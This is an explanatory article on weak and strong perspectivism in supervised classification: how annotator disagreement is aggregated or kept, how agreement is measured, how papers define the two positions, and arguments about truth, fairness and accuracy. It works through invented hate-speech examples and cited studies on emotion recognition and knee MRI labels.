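# Strong and weak perspectivism: keeping annotators' viewpoints when training classifiers on subjective labels

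## Annotators, majority votes and the single correct label

Supervised classification is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to sort items into categories from examples that people have already sorted. Spam filters work this way, as do systems that look for hate speech on social media or signs of injury in medical scans. The people who sort the examples are called annotators, and the category an annotator gives an item is called a label. Annotators often disagree, so whoever builds the classifier has to decide what it should learn from an item that three people put in one category and two put in another.

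When annotators disagree, the usual practice is to take a majority vote, keep the winning label and drop the rest. Perspectivism is a research programme that objects to this practice. Weak perspectivists gather several viewpoints and then reduce them to one label per item, while strong perspectivists keep the separate labels when they train the classifier, when they test it, or both. The issue matters most for subjective tasks. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, counts a task as subjective when facts about the judges influence their judgement. Two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both be reporting their opinions accurately, whereas if they disagree about whether a word is a noun or a verb, one of them has probably made a mistake or misread the rules.

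### From several labels to one

An annotation project needs a set of items, guidelines that describe what to look for, a list of permitted labels and some annotators. The annotators may be experts or crowd workers from a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Basile notes that researchers use the word "expert" loosely, and it can include victims of hate speech, activists, or the researchers' own students and friends. Experts typically label every item, while crowd workers label varying numbers of items and most of them never see most of the set.

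Aggregation then turns several annotators' labels for an item into one. The simplest method is the majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose. Some teams instead discuss disputed items or bring in another annotator to settle them. The result is a gold standard, a dataset with one label per item, which later users treat as correct.

Developers use the gold standard in both training and testing. During training, the model assigns a probability to each category, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the gold label. During testing, developers run the model on items it has not seen and count how often its most probable category matches the gold label. A minority label that the vote removed therefore has no influence on what the model learns, and if the model predicts that label in testing, the prediction is counted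 as an error.

In an invented example, five annotators judge whether four posts are hateful, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. T1 and T2 belong to the group that the posts target, and O1, O2 and O3 do not.

| | T1 | T2 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Majority vote | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% hateful |
| Post 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% hateful |
| Post 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% hateful |
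| Post 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% hateful |

The majority vote produces a single category, called a hard label. A soft label gives the share of annotators who chose each category, so post 2 is 40% hateful and 60% not hateful. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020), in *As if sand were stone*, derive both from the same list of annotators' labels and point out that reducing many labels to a single best one always loses some information. The soft label loses less, since it preserves the size of the minority. The five middle columns of the table hold the disaggregated labels, which record each judgement separately, along with who made it.

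### Measuring agreement

Before they aggregate, researchers usually measure how far the annotators agree. A plain count of matches flatters them, because people who label at random also match some of the time. (Two annotators who toss a coin over every post will agree on about half.) Krippendorff's alpha is a coefficient that corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

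α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement that researchers observe and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Alpha is 1 when the annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would have them do. It can also go below 0, if they agree even less than that.

For each post in the table, the five annotators' labels form ten pairs. All pairs agree on posts 1 and 4, and six disagree on each of the other two, so the observed disagreement is 12 pairs out of 40, or 0.30. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twenty (nine 1s and eleven 0s) differ, which is 99/190, or about 0.52. Alpha is then 1 − 0.30/0.52, or roughly 0.42.

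That is a poor score by the usual standards. Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli (2022), in *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition*, report that Krippendorff recommends relying on data with an alpha above 0.8, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and discarding anything lower. A researcher who followed this rule would discard the table, which is sensible if alpha is low because the annotators were careless or the guidelines vague. But T1 and T2 may have read post 2 very carefully and simply found it hateful. Basile objects that on a subjective task, alpha and similar measures mix the difficulty of the task with real differences of opinion, so the number no longer has a clear meaning.

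### The assumption of one correct label

The vote and the threshold both assume that every item has one correct label and that an annotator who gives a different one has made an error. Few people state this assumption, which Basile calls an "unwritten postulate" of language annotation.

If the assumption holds, voting works very well. For example, when each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Voting also takes little effort and fits existing tools. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) traces the dominance of voting to annotation platforms designed around a single output label, a convention that most later pipelines inherited.

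Aroyo and Welty (2015) made the best-known attack on the assumption in *Truth Is a Lie*. They had been asking annotators to read sentences from medical texts and identify the relation each one expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence said that patients with severe renal failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". "Cause" meant that the drug is sufficient to bring on the condition, while "side effect" meant only that the condition may arise from it. Aroyo and Welty found that most experts could not distinguish the two when they read the sentence. Both answers were reasonable, and the text gave no basis for choosing between them.

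They went on to list seven "myths" of annotation. The first is that each example has one correct interpretation, and the second is that disagreement is bad. They challenged the second with two sentences about antibiotics and typhus. When the sentence said that antibiotics are the first-line treatment, every annotator picked "treats". When it said that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, so DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus, the annotators' answers varied widely. The disagreement reflected how clearly the sentence expressed a relation, which is useful to know when training a model on it.

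Aroyo and Welty argue that stricter guidelines, which a defender of gold standards might propose as a remedy, remove disagreement by making annotators choose labels they may not believe. They cite guidelines from 2002 that treated geographic relations as static. Annotators who followed this rule had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington, based on a sentence in which she had come somewhere else to get away from the city.

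Aroyo and Welty also make the much broader claim that all truth outside mathematics is relative. Their practical argument needs only some items with more than one reasonable label, and the gadolinium sentence is a fair example. They still treat some disagreement as error, since their system counts workers as low quality if they persistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. How much disagreement is error remains an open question.

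One way to tell random slips from real differences of interpretation is to collect more labels. The slips should average out as the number of annotators grows, whereas the differences should remain. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's result on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the disagreement persisted as more ratings came in and that noise alone could not explain it.

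In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describe the single-truth approach as still the prevailing one. They add that crowd workers frequently report that requesters frown on subjective answers, and that workers can lose their pay for departing from the instructions. Financial pressure may therefore explain some of the agreement in existing datasets.

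### Faces and knees

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) set out weak and strong perspectivism. In it, Cabitza and colleagues examine how well a majority vote represents the people who cast it, using two studies. In an emotion-recognition study, the average alpha was .44. In a radiology study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images with an average alpha of .76. None of the experts agreed with the majority decision on more than 89% of cases. They conclude that in both studies the majority label either represented everyone poorly or properly expressed the views of very few.

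The emotion figures come from the experiment by Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli. They showed 198 students thirty stills from a video of an online class and asked them to rate how strongly each face expressed each of seven emotions. About half the students watched the video first, for context, which made little difference on most measures. Alpha ranged from .32 to .66, depending on the emotion and how the researchers encoded the answers, so every value fell below Krippendorff's minimum.

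Alpha measures how much annotators agree with one another, corrected for chance. It doesn't determine how often they match the majority vote, so the 2023 paper is wrong to interpret the .44 as meaning that annotators agreed with the majority less than half the time. In the table of four posts, alpha is almost the same, at 0.42, but the annotators match the majority vote in 16 of their 20 judgements (80%). The emotion study is good evidence that people read faces differently, but it doesn't show that most of them were usually outvoted.

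The alpha for the radiology case also needs correcting, almost certainly from .76 to .63. The images were 417 MRI scans of knees, plus ten repeats to check each radiologist's consistency. *As if sand were stone* and *The Elephant in the Machine*, both 2020 reports of the study, give an alpha of .63 and a raw agreement of .82. Chance disagreement on a yes-or-no label cannot be much above one half, so a raw disagreement of .18 allows an alpha of about .64 at most. The correction matters if you take the thresholds seriously, since .76 permits tentative conclusions and .63 does not.

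The 89% ceiling doesn't depend on alpha. It means that even the radiologist who agreed with the majority most often would have disagreed with it on about 47 images.

Unlike the faces, the knee scans came with reference labels from Stanford, so the researchers could check the majority vote against them. On average the radiologists were right 81% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the thirteen would have been wrong on about one image in two hundred. According to *The Elephant in the Machine*, the majority was wrong on 61 images, or one in seven, and on 25 of those at least ten of the thirteen radiologists chose the wrong answer. Presumably they misread the same hard scans. So even where it is reasonable to believe in a single correct label, a large majority is weaker evidence for it than it would be if errors were independent.

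### Who disagreed

Hate speech has no Stanford reference labels, and who the annotators are may matter more. Posts 2 and 3 in the table show how this information can be lost. Both get a majority label of 0 and a soft label of 40% hateful. Aroyo and Welty's method, which adds up the annotators' choices for each sentence, would also represent them identically, as two votes for and three against.

But on post 2 the annotators split exactly by group, with both members of the targeted group calling the post hateful and all three outsiders saying it isn't. On post 3 both groups are divided, with T1 and O3 saying yes and T2, O1 and O2 saying no. Post 2 might contain an insult that outsiders fail to recognise, and post 3 might just be ambiguous. Only the disaggregated labels, together with a record of each annotator's group, can help someone deciding what to do about the posts tell these cases apart.

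The majority label for post 2 also depends on whom the researchers happened to hire. If one outsider were replaced with a third member of the targeted group who shared T1's and T2's view of the post, the label would change from 0 to 1. With the current annotators, O1 and O2 match the gold standard on all four posts, and T1 matches it on two.

A single post proves little. If exactly two of the five annotators call a post hateful and it is pure chance which two, they will be T1 and T2 one time in ten. Some evidence suggests that the pattern is real in general. Munir and colleagues cite research in which annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial identity. To tell whether the pattern is real in a particular dataset, a researcher would need to see the same split recur over many posts, which is impossible if the dataset records only the result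 of each vote.

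## What weak and strong perspectivism each require

A team that records which annotator gave each label can still lose that information when it trains a model, tests it or acts on its output. "Weak" and "strong" perspectivism describe how far through this process the annotators' viewpoints stay separate. Researchers define the boundary differently, so an experiment that counts as strong under one paper's definition can be weak under another's.

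### The original definitions

The definitions come from a paper by Cabitza and colleagues. Its 2021 preprint had an additional author, Michael Fell, and Basile as lead author, so some later papers credit the definitions to "Basile et al." and others to "Cabitza et al."

On this account, weak perspectivists try to collect as many labels from as many annotators as they can for each item, then reduce them to a single label, mostly by some kind of majority vote. It also counts as weak perspectivism if several experts discuss an item and sum up the discussion in one position without writing down separate labels, as long as everyone involved could express a view.

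Strong perspectivists collect several labels for an item and "keep them all in the subsequent phases of training or benchmarking". Benchmarking means testing models against a reference dataset. Cabitza and colleagues say the easiest way to keep all the labels is to copy each item once for every label it received. Post 2 in the table of four posts would then appear five times in the training set, labelled hateful twice and not hateful three times, and any ordinary training program could use the set.

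Weak perspectivism is hard to tell apart from ordinary practice, which also collects labels from several annotators and combines them by vote. Cabitza and colleagues give two reasons for wanting several labels even when the output must be a single one. Researchers may distrust individual annotators, or they may recognise that people can classify the same item differently without being wrong. Distrust is the traditional reason for voting, so a team that hires three crowd workers per post purely to catch careless mistakes arguably meets the definition without any interest in perspectives. Cabitza and colleagues do describe many existing methods for learning from crowd workers as weakly perspectivist. In the 2023 version, they add that weak perspectivists should take into account "ideally the judgments of all, equally", which sounds more demanding, but a few lines later they allow votes that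 count some annotators more than others.

They later write that a perspectivist approach has to preserve the multiplicity of labels "instead of getting rid of it by majority voting". Taken literally, this rules out weak perspectivism. They were probably describing the programme they hoped for, with the weak version as a first step towards it.

Because the definition of strong perspectivism uses the word "or", a team can meet it either by training on everyone's labels and testing against the majority vote, or by training on the majority vote and testing against everyone's labels. Cabitza and colleagues seem to have intended this, since their examples of work on strong perspectivism include a 2021 method by Gordon and colleagues that brings disagreement into the evaluation of models. Gordon and colleagues used it to show that the usual scores often overstate how well traditional models perform.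 By that standard, a classifier trained only on majority labels can be part of a strongly perspectivist project without being changed.

Copying items is nearly the same as training on soft labels, which Cabitza and colleagues also include in their review of perspectivist work. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss that is large when a model gives low probability to the labels people chose. If p is the probability the model gives to "hateful", the five copies of post 2 contribute −2 log p − 3 log(1 − p), five times the loss for a soft label of 40%. Both methods therefore push the model towards the same prediction for each item. They differ only in that copying gives more weight to items with more annotators. So if copying items counts as strong perspectivism, training on soft labels must count too.

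### How later authors moved the line

Basile has also put the strong position more strictly. In the preface to *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2022) wrote that strong perspectivism extends to the full pipeline of natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language), including modelling, evaluation and explanation. In the abstract of a keynote talk, Basile describes a line of research that proposes to "never aggregate human annotations" and to use the variation in labels both for building models and for evaluating them, rather than for only one of them.

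In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) read strong perspectivism strictly, as preserving the diversity of perspectives throughout the whole classification pipeline. They criticize Davani and colleagues, whose well-known 2022 model predicts each annotator's label separately, for combining the predictions into one label before scoring them.

Vitsakis and colleagues only partly avoid this problem in their own experiment. They trained a similar model for a competition on learning from disagreement, using a loss that compared each annotator's predicted label with the label that annotator gave. But the competition scored entries on hard and soft labels, and they stopped training when the soft-label score was best. Their choice of which version of the model to keep therefore still depended on a measure that pools the annotators.

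*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 37 papers, changed the meaning of weak perspectivism. It defines the weak version as only collecting and analysing disaggregated labels, and the strong version as using those labels in "training and/or benchmarking". The weak definition doesn't mention choosing a single label. Experts who discuss an item and agree on a label are weak perspectivists for Cabitza and colleagues, but they aren't perspectivists under the survey's definitions because they produce no disaggregated labels. A team that publishes everyone's labels and studies the patterns in them, but never trains a model, is weak according to the survey, even though it doesn't reduce each item's labels to one.

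Frenda and colleagues also tie the two terms to what researchers intend. They excluded work that uses disagreement mainly to build better classifiers, including a method for training on soft labels, because it doesn't aim to model people's points of view. Yet such work uses disaggregated labels in training, which is all their definition of strong perspectivism requires. Intent is an awkward criterion because two teams could run the same code on the same data and end up in different categories.

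They also say that the model by Davani and colleagues was tested on individual labels, which conflicts with the account that Vitsakis and colleagues give. On the loose reading, this model, one of the field's standard examples, qualifies either way because it learned from separate labels. On the strict reading, it qualifies only if it was also tested on individual labels.

### One label at the end

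Papers also disagree about what a strong perspectivist model must produce. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (Creangă and Dinu, 2024) allows a strong perspectivist to aim for a single target label, provided that the model learns from unaggregated labels. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls an approach weak if it considers several perspectives only during annotation, and strong if the model's output also contains several perspectives.

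A neural network that Rodrigues and Pereira published in 2018 can be classed as strong or weak, depending on the definition. Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Beyond Consensus* that it has an extra layer for each annotator, which learns how reliable and how biased that annotator is. Developers need the separate labels to train these layers, but after training they can remove the layers and use the network underneath, which gives one answer per item. Cabitza and colleagues list the network among strong approaches, and Creangă and Dinu's definition would also count it as strong. Khurana and colleagues' definition would make it weak when used this way.

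Creangă and Dinu also name a "radical" variant, in which researchers train a separate model for each annotator. This variant concerns only training, so it can still fall short of strong perspectivism. In their experiment, they trained one model on the labels of a liberal man and another on those of a moderately conservative woman, who had both labelled the same 290 social media posts. Aggregating the two models' outputs raised the F1 score, which combines how many flagged posts are truly offensive with how many offensive posts the model finds, from 0.30 to 0.36. That is a small difference on few posts. The method also ended in one combined answer, so the score doesn't show whether the models captured the man's views, the woman's views or neither.

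*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, published in May 2026, added beliefs about truth to the definitions. It describes weak perspectivism as assuming that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it than others, and strong perspectivism as assuming that several valid answers coexist and that correctness depends on the group.

The original definitions describe what a team does with its labels and don't require either belief about truth. A moderator might think that T1 and O1 are both right about post 2 and still take a vote, because the post has to stay up or come down. Someone else might believe that every knee scan has one correct diagnosis and still keep the radiologists' labels separate to learn what each of them tends to miss. Cabitza and colleagues list models of typical human errors among the benefits of perspectivism.

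Some researchers no longer use the distinction. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) call an approach "perspectivist" if it keeps individual annotators' perspectives and tries to model their labels or the distribution of those labels. This definition excludes projects that take a majority vote, however many people they consult.

### A test for each stage

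Since the labels "weak" and "strong" are so unsettled, it's more informative to ask what happened to the viewpoints at each stage of a project. Take two annotators who disagree about an item, such as T1, who finds post 2 hateful, and O1, who doesn't. Then ask whether anyone could still tell them apart:

- **Collection:** does each of them get to give a separate judgement?
- **Storage:** does the dataset record which of them gave which label?
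- **Training target:** does the model learn from T1's label as T1's and O1's label as O1's?
- **Model output:** can the model predict "hateful" for T1 and "not hateful" for O1?
- **Evaluation:** does the score get worse if the model mixes the two of them up?
- **Decision:** can the person or program that acts on the output see that they would disagree?

The definitions above stop at evaluation or explanation. The decision also belongs on the list because a team can preserve every viewpoint until then and still lose them by giving a moderator a single number.

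Swapping two annotators' labels is a quick way to check whether their viewpoints have merged. If T1 and O1 trade labels on post 2, the majority label is still 0 and the soft label is still 40% hateful, so neither shows who held which view. The list of individual labels does change. If a swap never changes the result, the viewpoints have merged. But a change doesn't always mean they have been kept separate. In a weighted vote, a swap might flip the winning label, which still wouldn't show who chose it.

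Here is how five common designs fare. "Share only" means that the size of the disagreement survives but not who disagreed.

| Design | Collection | Storage | Training target | Output | Evaluation | Decision | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts discuss and agree on one label | If they speak up | No | No | No | No | No | Weak | Weak |
| Majority vote, with individual labels released | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Weak | Weak |
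| Training and testing on soft labels | Yes | Depends on the release | Share only | Share only | Share only | Share only | Strong | Not strong |
| One output per annotator, scored on the majority label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on use | Strong | Not strong |
| One output per annotator, scored per annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on use | Strong | Strong, if the decision keeps them apart |

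Expert deliberation loses the viewpoints earliest. Two radiologists may openly disagree during the meeting, but the dataset records only the conclusion. Some views may never come up, because people can feel intimidated in group debates. Cabitza and colleagues mention this intimidation as one reason for perspectivism, so it is also a reason not to count a meeting as a perspectivist method.

A team that takes a majority vote and also releases the individual labels is weakly perspectivist in its own experiments, because it trains its model on the vote and scores it by agreement with the vote. But other people can still use the same data for a stronger approach. The test for perspectivism therefore applies to projects, and a dataset by itself can pass only the first two stages.

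### The cases that depend on the reading

Soft-label training, which teaches a model to predict the share of annotators who chose each category, easily satisfies the loose reading. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* lists it as a typical strong method, and *Perspectives in Play*, from 2025, presents it as a "multi-perspective approach" for building perspective-aware models. It keeps a good deal more information than a majority vote, since a model can learn that post 2 divides people and post 4 doesn't. But the model can't tell post 2 from post 3, because the labels don't record who disagreed. Vitsakis and colleagues likewise distinguish capturing the level of disagreement from capturing perspectives.

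Information about the annotators may be lost before training starts. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 labels for each pair of sentences, but only their distribution was released. Creangă and Dinu argue that this repeats the mistake of weak perspectivism, because nobody can work out which kinds of people read a sentence in which way. This makes them inconsistent about soft labels, since they also list soft-label classification among the main ways of embracing variation. The stage-by-stage test places the loss at storage, where ChaosNLI keeps the amount of disagreement but not who gave which label, and no later method can recover that information.

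A model with one output per annotator keeps their views separate in its predictions, but scoring it on the majority label loses that advantage. Suppose two such models predict how the five annotators will label post 2. Model A gets all five right. Model B predicts that O2 and O3 will call the post hateful and that T1, T2 and O1 won't, so it is right only about O1. Both models get the same score because the majority of their predictions, like the majority of the annotators' labels, is "not hateful".

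| | T1 | T2 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Majority | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual labels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |

Models A and B both predict the correct majority label and the correct share, but B predicts the opposite of the targeted group's views. Only a separate score for each annotator would expose this error, so developers who choose between models using the majority label or the soft label have no reason to prefer A.

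On the loose reading, the whole project still counts as strong because the team kept the separate labels in training. That seems too generous if the point was to represent T1 and T2. Many real projects are similar. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite a 2022 finding that most perspectivist papers still evaluated their models against averaged "gold" labels. They think the underlying problem is that models typically produce a single output, and researchers can judge that output only by how close it is to the aggregated label. Lo and Casola (2025) found that evaluation practices in perspectivism still vary widely.

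Scoring per annotator fixes this. Lowmanstone and colleagues, for instance, calculate a model's error separately for each annotator, so errors on T1's labels stay visible even if the model predicts O1's correctly. Even then, the last stage depends on how people use the predictions. If T1 and O1 can each set their own filter, the platform can hide post 2 from one and show it to the other. If the platform must make one choice for everybody, a moderator can still look at the separate predictions first. But if the system averages them and passes on "40% hateful", the moderator learns no more than from a soft label. Under a strict definition that includes the decision, a model can therefore be classed as strong only together with its use.

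The loose reading is more practical for naming a research area, since the strict one would exclude much of the work people call perspectivist. But the strict reading is the relevant one when judging whether a system represents anyone in particular.

### Groups and simulated annotators

The test also depends on whether the annotators are individuals or groups. The classifier in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* was trained on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults, and predicts which social and political groups will rate an image more favourably. It can make different predictions for a Democratic woman and a Republican man, but must make the same prediction for two people with the same recorded characteristics, even if they disagree.

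On post 3, T1 says yes and T2 says no, so a model that makes one prediction for the targeted group has to be wrong about one of them. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* counts predictions per group as strong perspectivism, which is reasonable if the research question is about groups. But the minority within each group then loses its label, much as the minority does in an ordinary vote.

In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) define the two positions in the usual way, with weak perspectivism ending in one aggregated label, but their experiment uses the terms differently. They asked Llama2-13B, a language model from Meta, to label texts while playing annotators with particular backgrounds. The prompts described individuals in the "strong" condition and groups in the "weak" condition. They did not aggregate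 the labels in the weak version of their hate speech data, which still has six for each of 1,120 tweets, and they scored the models trained on it against the individual simulated annotators. Their finding that some methods do better under "weak" perspectivism is therefore about how to write the prompts, and it isn't evidence for or against aggregation.

By the stage-by-stage test, both versions keep each annotator's labels separate at every stage from storage to evaluation, but they are weak at collection. On the same tweets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the six human annotators and between 0.55 and 0.81 for the simulated ones, depending on the condition and on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Much of the human disagreement was therefore missing from the collected data, and keeping every label afterwards couldn't restore it.

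The test starts from two annotators who chose different labels, so it misses differences between annotators who chose the same one. Creangă and Dinu point out that two people can choose the same label for such different reasons that their agreement is misleading. For example, T1 and O1 both call post 1 hateful, but T1 might be objecting to what it claims about a group and O1 to a single word in it. If the post's author replaced that word, T1 and O1 might no longer agree, and no one could have predicted that from a table of 1s and 0s. Creangă and Dinu propose asking annotators to justify each label and storing the justifications in the dataset.

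## Why keep disagreement: arguments about truth, fairness and accuracy

Keeping T1's and O1's labels apart costs money because several people have to label each item. It also complicates training because most standard methods expect one label per item. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks but list six benefits. They say, for example, that some phenomena can't be reduced to one category, that majority votes legitimise the majority's opinion, and that models that learn from uncertain labels may perform better. Frenda and colleagues similarly hope for "better, fairer, and more transparent" models. These reasons are very different, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

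| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Some items have no single correct label. A gold standard presents every item as having one. | The gold standard misdescribes those items. |
| Fairness | A vote removes the views of the people who lose it. Some of them have a special claim to be heard, for instance because the posts target them. | The vote treats those people unfairly. |
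| Accuracy | The separate labels contain information that the winning label lacks. A model can use it to predict better. | Developers who want accurate predictions should train on the separate labels. |

Only the truth argument depends on how many correct labels an item has.

### Items with more than one right answer

In the easiest cases, several labels are correct at once. Fleisig and colleagues mention a painting of a bird, which an annotator could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Accepting this doesn't require relativism, since both labels are true. A dataset that allows only one label per picture is misleading, but letting each annotator choose several, as Cabitza and colleagues recommend, fixes this and may leave no disagreement to keep.

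Contradictory answers are a harder case. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons why a question that receives them might have no correct answer. First, the task may be underspecified. For example, whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird depends on what the researchers want the label for, which they can explain in the instructions. Second, people who fully understand the task may still reasonably disagree, in which case better instructions won't help.

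Persistent disagreement doesn't prove that people differ reasonably. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which experts identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half of the cases, and group deliberation didn't completely resolve the disagreement. Presumably each patient still either had the disease or didn't. In the 2021 version of their paper, Cabitza and colleagues place phenomena on an "intersubjectivity spectrum" according to how far people agree about them. They call full objectivity "a mirage" because every judgement depends on its circumstances, even one made by a sensor. But a thermometer's reading depends on where it hangs, and that spot still has a correct temperature. A phenomenon's place on the spectrum doesn't settle how many right answers it has.

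Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical test. They start from a model with one truth per item, in which annotator i's label for item j on occasion t is

Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is the item's true label, β<sub>j</sub> is error due to the item's difficulty, ρ<sub>i</sub> is the annotator's stable tendency to err in some direction, and σ<sub>ijt</sub> covers temporary causes of error, such as tiredness. Their second model lets the true label vary by annotator as well as by item. They also offer a diagnostic to determine which model better describes a task.

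This is useful for deciding whether to aggregate, but it can't establish the truth premise by itself. Suppose T1 calls every post with a certain word hateful and O1 never does. This pattern would probably fit individual truths well, yet O1 might not know what the word means. Statistics can show that a disagreement is systematic, but whether both sides are right depends on what the researchers asked.

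### What "valid" commits a perspectivist to

Perspectivists often defend minority labels by calling them valid. Khurana and colleagues describe subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths, and Frenda and colleagues write that "differing but equally valid points of view" are common in many language tasks.

On the most ambitious reading, correctness is relative. Post 2 is hateful for T1 and not hateful for O1, and no further fact settles whether it is hateful. A more modest claim is that the labels represent the views of some population. This requires good sampling, which researchers often lack. Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, so even a dataset that kept all their labels wouldn't represent the country.

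The least demanding reading treats annotation as an opinion survey. "T1 considers post 2 hateful" is an ordinary fact about T1, and O1 can accept it without changing their mind about the post.

The survey reading is enough for most of what strong perspectivists do. When a model predicts T1's label, researchers can check the prediction against the label T1 chose. Every such prediction has one correct answer, even if nobody settles whether the post is hateful.

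Authors don't always make clear which reading they intend. Frenda and colleagues list task difficulty among the sources of "valid disagreement". By that definition, a radiologist who misses an injury on a difficult scan disagrees validly, so "valid" here seems to mean little more than "not careless" and can't mean "correct".

The name "perspectivism" also suggests a connection with philosophy. Nietzsche wrote in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887) that there is "only a perspective knowing". He was attacking the idea of a knower with no standpoint or interests. He added that the more eyes we bring to a thing, the more complete our "objectivity" about it will be, which does not imply that every standpoint is equally good.

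The philosopher Ronald Giere developed a perspectivism about science in a 2006 book. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Perspectivism*, a review of a later essay collection, describes it as a middle ground between relativism and realism. Giere's main example was colour, which he considered real but dependent on a perspective. He also compared perspectives to views of a building. Metapsychology's *Scientific Perspectivism*, a review of his book, explains that each view reveals a truth but not the whole truth. The comparison works if T1 and O1 are reporting whether the post offends them. It works less well if they are answering the same question about the post itself, because the front view of a building doesn't contradict the back view.

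Philosophers don't agree on what perspectivism claims. *Putting Realism in Perspectivism* (Votsis, 2012) examines four versions and argues that one is plainly false and another is true but compatible with realism.

Perspectivism in machine learning appears to share only its name with the philosophical kind. Cabitza and colleagues base their case on measurement theory and studies of annotators, and discuss neither Nietzsche nor Giere. Their remark about sensors resembles Giere's view of scientific instruments, but they don't develop it. The philosophers' arguments, and objections to them, therefore don't apply to perspectivist classifiers without further work.

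### Fairness to the people who lose the vote

Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that aggregated labels disproportionately match those of white annotators. People who argue for keeping disagreement on grounds of fairness object mainly to this disparity, and their objection would still apply if every post had one correct label.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) distinguishes excluding a minority view from weakening it. On post 2, a majority vote excludes T1's and T2's view, and a soft label weakens it. Neither method gives T1 and T2 extra weight for belonging to the targeted group.

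Whether a method should do so depends on what "fair" means. Frenda and colleagues write of "giving the same weight to all voices", while Vitsakis and colleagues want to amplify minority views. These aims conflict on post 2. If T1's and T2's votes each counted double, "hateful" would win four to three. On post 3, where the targeted group is divided, "not hateful" would win by the same margin.

So a weighted vote can distinguish the two posts, even though it is a weakly perspectivist method. The fairness argument is a good objection to giving every annotator's vote equal weight, but it doesn't show that the labels must stay separate through training. Keeping the individual labels does let other people check the weights and choose different ones.

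Keeping disagreement doesn't help people who were never asked for their judgements. If T1 and T2 had never been hired, a moderator would have learned nothing about their views from the preserved labels of O1, O2 and O3. *D3CODE* (2024) compared judgements of offensiveness from annotators in different regions, and found that recruiting from specific regions could lead to a very different aggregated dataset. Disagreement was greatest on items that mentioned social groups, whose labels had an average standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.31 for items chosen for their moral content.

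Some versions of the fairness argument even require that a correct answer exists. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a body of feminist philosophy about what people can learn from their social position. On this theory, people who reflect together on a form of oppression and resist it develop concepts and skills for recognising it. Belonging to the oppressed group isn't enough to acquire this standpoint, and outsiders can acquire it if they take part in that work. Perhaps T1 and T2 have it and so recognise an insult in post 2 that O1 misses.

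In that case, the vote was unfair to T1 and T2 and also produced the wrong answer. But then O1 was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone's perspective is equally valid. A perspectivist can say that the people a post targets know better, or that all the annotators are right, but it is difficult to say both about the same question.

### Disagreement as information

The accuracy argument holds even for knee scans, which have a correct diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues cite medical-imaging studies in which models classified more accurately when trained on both the experts' consensus and each expert's own labels. A model can also learn from the separate labels which scans are hard.

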